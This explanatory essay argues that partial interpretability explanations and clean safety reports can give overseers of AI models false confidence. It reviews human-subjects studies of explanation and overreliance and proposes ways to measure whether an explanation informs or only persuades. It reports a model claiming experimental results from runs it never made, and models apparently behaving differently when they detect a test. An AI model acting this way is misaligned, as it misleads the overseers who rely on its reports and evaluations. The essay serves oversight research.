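# How Partial Explanations of Neural Networks Can Give Overseers False Confidence, and How to Report Them

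## Explanations, overseers and false confidence

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. AI companies now include its findings in the documents they publish when they release a model, and people who must make decisions about the model read them there. The explanations are incomplete, some are wrong, and several well-known ones failed when other researchers retested them. A reader can still come away more confident that a model is safe, or that it is dangerous, than the evidence justifies.

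### What is inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in text or an image as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them in a series of layers, and produces an answer. The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers the network multiplies by. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The *internal activity*, or activations, consists of the intermediate results the network computes for each input, so it changes when the input does.

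Developers design the process that trains a neural network, but they do not set its weights by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. A researcher who has the files can print every weight and activation, but the printout doesn't show what the numbers are for. A large network has billions of these numbers, and its single neurons (the units whose outputs make up the internal activity) tend to respond to several unrelated things, so a label that fits a neuron on one input may be wrong on the next.

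The network may also use a method that nobody would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. It used a Fourier transform, a tool from the mathematics of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Sharkey and colleagues also mention image models that recognise a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it. Such a model could do very well on a test set full of anglers' photographs but fail to recognise a fish in the sea.

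Overseers can test a network's behavior without examining its internals. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a network that passes a test case has passed that test case, "and nothing more". This is too strong if the tests are a fair sample of later use, since a thousand passes are then evidence about the next input. But nobody has a fair sample of what a new network will encounter after release, and a network may behave differently when an input looks like a test. Overseers therefore also want evidence from inside the network.

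### The main kinds of explanation

An *explanation*, in what follows, is any account of why a network gives its outputs.

A *saliency map* covers one input at a time and marks the parts of it that most affected the output. On an X-ray, for instance, it might colour the pixels on which a diagnosis depended.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a network's internal activity. For example, they might record the activity for true statements and false ones, then train the probe to tell the two sets apart. If it succeeds, the activity contains information about the concept, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information.

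A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites internal activity as a combination of a few items, called *features*, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope features will be easier to interpret than neurons. They (or another AI model) look at the inputs on which a feature is active and give the feature a name, such as "flattery".

A *circuit* is a set of network parts and connections that researchers say carries out one task. They often find circuits by *activation patching*, which means replacing part of the network's internal activity with activity from another input and checking whether the output changes. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". If replacing one part's activity with its activity from "The capital of Italy is" changes the answer to "Rome", that part carries information about the country.

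The last kind of explanation is text. A user can ask a model why it gave an answer, or read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. A newer technique uses a separate model to turn the first model's internal activity into sentences. People need no training to read text, which makes it the easiest kind of explanation to believe.

### Who overseers are

An *overseer* is a person or body that uses evidence from others to decide whether an AI system may be trained further, released or used. The overseer may be a regulator, a company's board or a single official.

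Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a developer's account of a model's tests and risks, describes how the company decided whether to release the model. Specialists wrote up their findings on the model's capabilities and collected comments from colleagues. The file then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final determination of how the model changed the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. The company concluded that this risk remained low, but conceded that the conclusion "involves judgment calls" because the model had reached the ceiling of many of the tests with objective scores. Anthropic still held the model back from general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Only a small number of partners received it, for defensive work.

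The officer in this story did not run the experiments, and outside evaluators may be even further removed from them. METR (2026), a group that tests models before release, based its view of the later Claude Mythos 5.2 on some information that Anthropic provided and on API access, which let it send the model inputs and read the outputs. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text.

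Such files now include interpretability results. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an automated investigator examined transcripts with a tool that translates the model's internal activity at a given point in the text into a sentence. In one coding session, the model had written that its second strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had run nothing. The tool's output at that point included the phrase "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". Anthropic listed ten such patterns of behaviour. Overseers have to decide how far to trust its judgement that none of them indicated a significant misalignment concern, meaning a serious worry that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

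### Faithfulness and plausibility, trust and reliance

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from credit scoring in which the explanation for a decision cites "employment stability", which the model does not use. A rejected applicant would have no reason to doubt this explanation, because banks do care about steady jobs.

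An explanation can easily differ from how a system reaches its decisions because, as Martens and colleagues note, many explanation methods are a second algorithm added on top of the system they explain. Using information from inside the network helps, but *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that the explanation results from the same operation that produced the decision. According to *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), systems can also match on measures of prediction quality such as calibration (how well their stated confidence fits their record) and still differ by any amount in the fidelity of their explanations.

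There is a similar gap between what people report and what they do. *Reliance* means acting on a system's output, not just saying that one trusts it, and *overreliance* means acting on the output when it is wrong. An official can express serious doubts about a system in a questionnaire and still approve it. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026), which deals with AI agents whose actions a human must approve, therefore recommends that high-risk review interfaces measure "unsafe approval rather than trust alone". Explanations can increase reliance on wrong outputs as well as right ones, and a survey of stated trust could miss this.

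### Three ways to be partial

A *partial explanation* has low coverage (it leaves out some of the computation), narrow scope (it leaves out some of the inputs), or weak evidence that it is the right account.

*Coverage* is the share of a network's computation or behaviour that an explanation accounts for, always relative to a stated whole. For example, a circuit might account for 80% of a model's performance at choosing between "he" and "she". Its coverage is high relative to that task but close to zero relative to everything the model does. If a report gives only the 80% figure, readers may think the circuit explains most of the model's behaviour.

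*Scope* is the set of models, inputs and conditions on which researchers have tested the explanation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a common problem in which researchers disable part of a network and a behaviour disappears on the test set, but the same circuit then proves brittle on other kinds of input. The decoded sentences in Anthropic's system card also have a limited scope. Anthropic states that they came from transcripts its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and that all the internal activity came from an early snapshot of the model. A reader who remembers only the conclusion will apply it to the finished model and to transcripts that the monitoring did not flag.

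Weak evidence is harder to spot, because an accurate result may support a different claim from the one the reader has in mind. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. Suppose a probe predicts from the activity at one layer whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer produces it, since an earlier layer might encode another concept that drives both the activity and the refusal. Suppose researchers then overwrite the activity at that layer, and the rate of refusal changes. They now know that this change affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts devised to get round a model's safeguards). Claiming that a change would have stopped a particular jailbreak requires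 evidence about that case.

Sparse autoencoders and circuits have the same problem. A dictionary that reconstructs the internal activity well may be one of several that do. Removing a circuit may change a behaviour even if other parts of the network also produce it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) concludes that researchers who claim to have found a cause should state in the abstract which assumptions the claim needs. It argues that high scores for faithfulness or completeness show that a description is consistent with the model, but that a correlate of the true cause can be consistent with it too.

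Evidence is also weak without a *baseline*, which is either the result of the same procedure on something known to lack the claimed structure or the result of a much simpler method. A probe that detects lies with 90% accuracy is much less impressive if counting a few telltale words gets 89%.

An explanation can do well in one of these respects and badly in the others. For example, twenty careful experiments may establish beyond reasonable doubt how one model handles one type of sentence.

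### A clean report and two readers

*False confidence* is the part of an overseer's confidence that the evidence does not justify. With some invented numbers we can calculate it.

Before any interpretability work, an overseer thinks it 90% likely that a model is safe. Researchers then examine the model and write a clean report: they found nothing alarming. For a safe model such a report would appear 95% of the time. For an unsafe model it would appear 80% of the time, because the method misses most of what makes models unsafe. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is safe, given the clean report, is

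(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.855 / 0.935 ≈ 91.4%.

The report should therefore move the overseer by less than a point and a half. Now take a reader who starts from the same 90% but assumes that the method is good at its job, so that an unsafe model would pass only 10% of the time. Putting 0.10 in place of 0.80 gives 0.855 / 0.865, or 98.8%. It may help to picture a thousand models, of which 900 are safe:

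| Chance that an unsafe model passes | Safe models with a clean report | Unsafe models with a clean report | Confidence after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the true rate) | 855 | 80 | 91.4% |
| 10% (the reader's assumption) | 855 | 10 | 98.8% |

The difference, 7.4 percentage points, is false confidence. One clean report in 12 belongs to an unsafe model, but the mistaken reader believes it is one in 87 and so underestimates the danger about sevenfold. If the rule is to release a model at 95% confidence that it is safe, this reader would release it and the better-informed reader would not.

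The same mistake also misleads readers when a report is alarming. An alarming report would appear for 45 of the 900 safe models and 20 of the 100 unsafe ones, so a model that receives one is still about 69% likely to be safe. A reader who expects the method to catch 90 of the unsafe models would put that probability at 33%.

Every sentence in the clean report can be true. The researchers used the method they describe on the model they name, and they found nothing. But the report can omit the 80% figure, which comes from testing the method on models already known to be unsafe. The reader then assumes a figure, probably without noticing.

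Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a real case similar to the example. It bases its claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely partly on experience with earlier models and partly on an alignment assessment, which correspond roughly to the example's prior and report. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) explains why it is hard to know how much weight to give such an assessment for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from the model's automated behavioural audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge model found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models behave better when the situation looks like a test,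 unsafe ones will pass more often than they should. Readers of the card therefore have reason to trust the audit less, but they can't work out by how much.

Producing and using such reports naturally starts with learning how readers respond to explanations, because a true report can still mislead them. Researchers then test their result, state what it leaves out and write it up, and the overseer weighs the report.

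## What explanations do to the people who read them

### Empty reasons and irrelevant detail

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) describe an experiment on empty explanations at a university photocopier. An experimenter with five pages to copy asked people for permission to go first. When the experimenter gave no reason, 60% agreed. Adding "because I'm in a rush" raised this to 94%, and adding "because I have to make copies" raised it to 93%, even though the second reason added no information.

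People who retell the experiment often leave out the result for the larger request. When the experimenter had twenty pages, 24% of people agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed when given the real one. The groups were small, with 120 people in all. Folkes (1985), who partly replicated the study, found that even for small favours people were more willing when the reason was outside the asker's control, which suggests that they were listening. An empty reason may get a trivial request past somebody who isn't paying attention, but a request to approve an AI model isn't trivial.

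*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice. Some got no explanation, some got a real one, and some got a placebic one, which has the form of an explanation but contains no information. People reported similar trust after placebic and real explanations. With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. It also measured trust rather than how much people relied on the advice.

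Irrelevant detail can have a similar effect. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or a bad explanation. Half of the explanations also mentioned the brain in a way that added nothing to the logic. Novices, students on a neuroscience course and experts all preferred the good explanations. But the novices and students, unlike the experts, also found explanations that mentioned the brain more satisfying, and this effect was strongest for the bad explanations.

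This result has held up fairly well. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, list several successful replications and extend the finding to other sciences. People liked an explanation more when it referred to smaller parts or more fundamental processes, whether or not these were relevant. A related claim, that a picture of a brain makes an article more convincing, has much weaker support. Michael and colleagues (2013) found little or no effect across ten experiments.

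An explanation of a network's features and circuits consists almost entirely of lower-level detail, which is often what the reader needs. But if irrelevant detail would have been just as satisfying, the reader's satisfaction is no evidence that the explanation is right. Nobody in these studies had to act on what they read, so the studies don't show whether the extra satisfaction would change a decision.

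### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overrate how well they understand complicated things. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People say they know how a device works, then rate their understanding lower once they have to explain it. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) reports that later researchers reproduced the illusion for bicycles, voting and mental disorders, among other subjects. The illusion is stronger for causal systems than for facts such as the names of capitals, perhaps because people can tell much more easily whether they know a capital.

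One suggested cause is that people who can name the parts of a system at one level tend to assume they understand the levels below. In interpretability, a circuit diagram with an English label on every feature makes this mistake easy.

Chromik and colleagues tested whether the illusion extends to machine learning. Participants played private lenders on a fictional platform, where a model predicted each applicant's risk of default. A table showed how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the prediction from the average. These amounts, called Shapley values, are calculated with a method from game theory and add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. Participants then rated how well they understood the model as a whole, from 1 to 7.

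The 107 online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 on average before they saw any explanations and 4.75 afterwards. After they had written down how the model worked, tried to predict its outputs and seen their scores, the average fell to 3.64. Among another 40 participants, who worked with a moderator present, the average fell from 4.60 to 3.73. Their confidence had been poorly founded, since both groups averaged fewer than three correct answers on the eight test questions, and guessing would have got 1.86.

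The explanations account for less of this than the paper's title might suggest. The online participants were already at 4.33 when they had seen only predictions, and the explanations added less than half a point. Every group had seen explanations before taking the test, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from the humbling effect of a bad score. Attempting the test did not significantly lower anyone's confidence. Writing an explanation didn't either for the online group, whose confidence fell significantly only after they saw their results. An overseer who extrapolates from a few explained transcripts to a whole model is doing much the same thing as these lenders, but seldom gets a test score.

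### Advice from an AI

In most experiments on AI explanations, people answer questions with the help of an AI's recommendations, and some of them also see explanations. Researchers then compare how often people accept right and wrong recommendations. Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations help, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identified a common flaw. The AI was much better at the task than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people helped by the AI 74.6%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, and in this study people who always agreed with it would have been right 87.0% of the time.

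Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to the people's. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, with about 100 in each condition after screening, to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and stated confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short argument for the law questions. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the tasks.

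That average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and, on beer reviews and law questions, less accurate when it was wrong. On beer reviews, 53% of participants found expert-written explanations useful, compared with 38% for machine-made ones of the same type, but the expert-written explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

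Language models add explanations to their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied these explanations with 308 participants, who each answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The explanations gave supporting detail for the answer and were not presented as descriptions of how the model reached it. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it had an explanation and whether it had links to sources. The table shows the share of participants whose final answer matched Theta's.

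| What Theta gave | When its answer was right | When its answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more than right ones because the researchers had picked two-option questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so Theta's wrong answer was often the one people would have guessed. This also left less room for an explanation to raise agreement with wrong answers, so the 4.6-point rise may understate the effect on questions where people start out neutral.

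The ratings are more worrying than the agreement rates because people rated the justification almost the same whether the explanation supported a right answer (5.52 on a 7-point scale) or a wrong one (5.51). Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions, which are an overseer's main chance of finding an error. When no sources were provided, explanations reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up from 71.4% to 28.2% for right answers and from 65.3% to 27.6% for wrong ones.

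Explanations between people seem to work better. *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, cites research in which people explained financial answers to each other. The explanations spread truth more than falsehood, mainly because people explained right answers more richly, so listeners could use the quality of an explanation as a clue to whether the answer was right. Khanna and colleagues suggest that AI explanations lack this clue because they are about equally rich for right and wrong answers. Kim's nearly identical ratings fit this suggestion.

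Someone who wants to mislead people can exploit this. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people right and wrong answers, with explanations for the wrong ones written to persuade. In about two thirds of cases, people said they based their trust mainly on the explanation. In those cases, they rated their trust at 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. People who relied on their own knowledge distinguished the two better, giving wrong answers 4.47 and right ones 5.76. People also trusted wrong answers less when the questions were easy. Because every participant saw explanations, the study can't show how much people would have trusted the answers without them. But it shows that readers who judge by the explanation may be almost unable to tell which answers are wrong.

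Participants in such studies may not read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final choice. To check that people were reading, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of those shown it failed to follow it. People spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with their first answer. Overseers who expect a model to be safe might also skim a reassuring explanation.

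Spillner and colleagues analysed data from 283 people. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. These figures pool four groups, one of which saw no explanation, so they measure how well people told good advice from bad overall, not the effect of explanations. Written explanations multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 compared with no explanation, although the uncertainty runs from about 2 to 22. Among people who read text explanations, those without experience of AI switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. Those with experience switched 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

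The researchers did this exploratory analysis after the failed attention check ruined their original plan. The written explanations also came from a later round that used a different model, so the format was not the only thing that changed.

A second paper on the same task, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), compared simple highlighting with no explanation among 298 people and found no significant effect on overreliance. Two of its groups have the same sizes as the groups in the first round of the 2025 study, 72 and 74, so the papers probably share data and shouldn't count as independent evidence. The paper is most useful on the difference between trust and reliance. How much people said they trusted the AI had a correlation of only 0.25 with how often they agreed with it, so differences in stated trust account for about 6% of the variation in agreement.

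### Professionals

The evidence is mixed on whether experts use explanations better than other people do. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists, whose job is to build and inspect models, using two common interpretability tools, and surveyed 197. According to Chromik and colleagues' summary, even these users took the tools' charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model.

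*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with a preregistered controlled experiment on 119 machine learning practitioners. Practitioners with access to interpretability tools spent a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the tendency of people with limited time and attention to settle for an answer that seems good enough. A chart that looks like an answer gives them a reason to stop early. This experiment is closer to an overseer's work than most, because the practitioners had to understand a model rather than just accept or reject one prediction.

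In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely each of three possible causes was. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. About half also saw images that marked what had influenced the model.

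On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The explanations seem to have reduced the loss by about two points, but the confidence interval for that reduction runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the true effect could be a modest benefit or a small harm.

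The clinicians did no worse with explanations, which strictly speaking contradicts the idea that explanations make bad advice more persuasive. The result is still bad for oversight, because the explanations showed evidence of the bias but did not help the clinicians recover from the bad advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the images plainly marked irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

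An experiment by Khanna and colleagues shows more of the mechanism. They asked 257 Chinese medical students to diagnose 15 cases each, for a total of 3,855 diagnoses. The students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from a language model that was right 73.4% of the time, and then revised their numbers. For roughly half of the students, the advice included clinical reasons. Accuracy here means the probability a student gave to the correct diagnosis.

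The paper's abstract reports that explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when the AI was wrong. The main table instead shows a gain of 6.3 points (from 87.4% to 93.7%) and a loss of 4.9 (from 14.3% to 9.4%), and the text beside it gives 6.0 and 4.4. The paper puts the overall benefit at about 3.2 points, which fits the table and the text but not the abstract, whose figures would give only about 1.9. The direction is the same in all three versions, but the decimals are too inconsistent to quote with much confidence.

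The effect depended heavily on what the student thought beforehand:

| Student's first diagnosis | AI's advice | Final accuracy without explanation | Final accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations helped students most when their first diagnosis was wrong and the advice was good, and hurt them most when their first diagnosis was right and the advice was bad. (The paper's introduction describes the second group as students with uncertain opinions, but its results define the group by whether the first diagnosis was correct.) Before the bad advice, the students in that group had assigned the correct diagnosis a probability of 79.9% on average. Most of the drop came from the advice itself, which lowered that figure by about 44 points, while adding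 an explanation lowered it by another 14.

Khanna and colleagues also worked out how much a student ought to move. Suppose the student gives a diagnosis probability *p*, the AI recommends it, and the AI is right with probability *μ*. If its errors fall evenly on the other four diagnoses, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

*pμ* / (*pμ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *μ*)/4).

A student who thought a diagnosis 10% likely should raise that estimate to about 55% when an AI with 73% accuracy recommends it. The students' actual revisions implied that, with explanations, they assumed an accuracy of 88.2% when the AI was right and 79.2% when it was wrong. Assuming 88.2% accuracy would raise the same 10% estimate to 77%. Without explanations, the assumed accuracies were 83.9% and 75.8%. The students overrated the AI even without explanations, and explanations slightly increased this false confidence, which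 is the same kind that the clean report produces.

Whether explanations are worth having then depends on how often the AI is right. If they add *g* points when it is right and subtract *h* points when it is wrong, they help overall when its accuracy exceeds *h*/(*g* + *h*). With the main table's figures, that threshold is 4.9/11.2, or 44%, and the AI's accuracy was well above it. But this calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a point lost to bad advice matters ten times as much as a point gained from good advice, the threshold rises to 89%, and the same explanations do more harm than good. The difference may well be this large for an overseer, because releasing a dangerous model can do far more harm than delaying a safe one.

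Medical studies that report a benefit from explanations may not show that the explanations improved understanding. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so accuracy would rise whether explanations helped people understand the advice or just made them more likely to follow it. When studies include the AI's errors, explanations can add little to the benefit of the predictions alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

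### When explanations reduce overreliance

Explanations can also make people reject bad advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice rather than an unavoidable quirk of the mind. People can make the effort to check the AI's answer or accept it without any. They argue that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier studies because checking them took about as much work as doing the task.

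If an AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer pays 50 cents, a reliable check is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer pays only one cent, the check is worth at most a fifth of a cent, and a sensible person will not bother checking.

Across five studies, 731 participants chose which exit a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a coloured line from the start to the AI's chosen exit, and when the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the line made no detectable difference to overreliance, meaning how often people followed wrong advice. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance, because solving the maze was hard but spotting a line through a wall was comparatively easy. The same reduction appeared with 114 new participants, who also relied less on wrong advice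 when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent.

The form of the explanation also mattered. A list of directions ("left, up, right") gave the same path as the coloured line but was harder to check, and people who got the list relied on wrong advice about as much as people who got no explanation. In an exploratory version, the line changed colour after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.

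These mazes are an unusually favourable case, because the researchers paired every wrong answer with a visibly wrong explanation and people could check it against the maze on the screen. Mistakes were also easy to see in some of the exceptions from other studies. Three of Kim's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave the figures as 213 million out of about 430 million. People relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation. On book reviews, where most people could see the AI's mistakes, Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's preferred answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong.

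The clinicians in Jabbour's trial were also shown a visible error, but it didn't help them. An explanation is easy to check only if the reader knows what a bad one looks like. Everyone knows that a line shouldn't go through a wall, but to use a mark on an X-ray, a clinician has to realise that the model should not have looked there and that its prediction is therefore suspect.

Another approach is to change the procedure rather than the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier work by Buçinca and others on *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept advice, for example by making them wait for it. This reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also on right advice, and people did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. A related rule makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In the 2026 study by Spillner and colleagues, this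 increased overreliance, with or without explanations. The rule's effect seems to depend on the task, so an organisation that adopts it should test it.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, find that explanations have little average effect on performance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer et al., 2022) found that people shown explanations performed no better than people shown only the AI's predictions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. Explanations could still affect people's decisions, since the average would also be near zero if they helped when the AI's advice was right and hurt when it was wrong.

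### From single predictions to release decisions

The claim that explanations raise trust whether or not they are accurate is therefore fair for some readers and tasks, but wrong as a general law. It holds best for people with little expertise who read fluent text about a question they can't answer themselves. Medical students behaved in a similar way, though explanations still helped them on balance. The best trial of practising clinicians found no added harm from explanations of a biased model, but no reliable protection either. The claim fails when readers can quickly see that an explanation is wrong. The evidence is also stronger for reliance than for lasting trust in a system, because most of these experiments did not track trust over time.

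Almost all of this evidence concerns explanations of single predictions, shown to the people who use those predictions. None of the experiments gave participants a circuit, a dictionary of features or sentences decoded from a large model's internal activity, and then asked them whether to release the model. The closest are the studies of practitioners and of Chromik's lenders, who had to form a view of a whole model. Applying the results to overseers therefore requires extrapolation, and there are reasons to expect both weaker and stronger effects.

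Overseers have more time than a crowd worker who earns a few dollars, and far more at stake. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right about incentives, both should make overseers check more. Many also have technical training or colleagues who have it, and in the studies by Weisberg and Spillner knowledge gave some protection. But checking is usually much harder for an overseer than it was in the mazes. Finding out whether a circuit does what a report claims requires access to the model, suitable software and perhaps weeks of work, whereas reading the claim takes a minute. Vasconcelos and colleagues' framework, which predicts less overreliance in hard mazes, therefore predicts a good deal of overreliance among overseers.

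Overseers also get less feedback than Bansal's participants, who learned after every question whether they had been right. On book reviews, participants may have used this feedback to discount a visibly unreliable AI. An overseer makes only a handful of release decisions, and a hidden fault may not be found for months, if ever, so even a careful overseer has little opportunity to discover that a kind of explanation has been misleading them.

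## How to measure whether an explanation informs or only persuades

To find out whether an explanation misleads people, researchers can test it on cases where they already know the right answer.

### The two-by-two design

The researcher picks some cases in which the system is right and some in which it is wrong. Readers then see the system's answers either with an explanation or without one, at random, and accept or reject each answer. This gives four acceptance rates, as in these invented results:

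| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Answer and explanation A | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| Answer and explanation B | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

Explanation A only persuades. It raises acceptance by 15 points whether or not the answer is right, so a reader's agreement is no better a guide to the truth than before. Explanation B informs, because it widens the gap between how often readers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. A researcher can measure this effect by subtracting the change in acceptance of wrong answers from the change in acceptance of right ones, which gives 0 for A and 20 points for B. A real explanation can do some of both, so the researcher should also report the two changes separately.

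Making half of the answers wrong helps, because readers' accuracy is then 50% plus half the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Persuasion alone can't raise that accuracy. This design avoids the flaw that Bansal and colleagues found in many early studies.

Comparing acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by the percentage-point gap between them works less well when acceptance is very high or very low. Suppose readers accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and an explanation makes them slightly more willing to accept any answer. On the standard model of such judgements, which treats readers' impressions of right and wrong answers as two overlapping bell curves, the rates might rise to 96% and 69%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 27, although readers can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Researchers can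 avoid this problem by asking readers how probable it is that each answer is right, instead of asking for a yes or no. They then calculate how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

### Why not just ask people whether they trust the system?

A trust questionnaire usually produces one rating for the whole system. An informative explanation should raise trust in right answers and lower it in wrong ones, so average trust may not change, while an explanation that only persuades raises trust in both. A team that chooses the explanation with the highest trust ratings may therefore choose the most persuasive one.

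*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) tested an extreme case. Its 162 participants labelled data with help from SAL3, a supposedly smart system that actually chose its labels at random and was wrong half the time. Some participants also saw explanations, which an algorithm had built to make each label look plausible whether or not it was right. These participants rated their trust in SAL3 significantly higher than the others did, adopted its labels more often and felt more confident in their final answers. These results would have looked like a success in an ordinary product survey.

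Readers must also be unable to judge the answers without the explanation, since otherwise they can ignore it and the groups will look alike. Even a hard task, such as a maze, may have an answer that is easy to check. Sadeghi and colleagues contrast mazes with chess, where a weak player can see a move and not know whether it is good. But readers also need enough background to follow the explanation, or even an excellent one will be useless to them.

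The test should also be short. In Zhang, Tong and colleagues' *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, 47 people guessed occupations from 50 short biographies, and exactly one AI prediction in every block of five was wrong. In three of the four groups, acceptance of wrong predictions rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. If the wrong predictions in an experiment come late, the effect of tiredness or growing familiarity with the system could be mistaken for an effect of the explanation.

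### Traces, one-sided explanations and arguments on both sides

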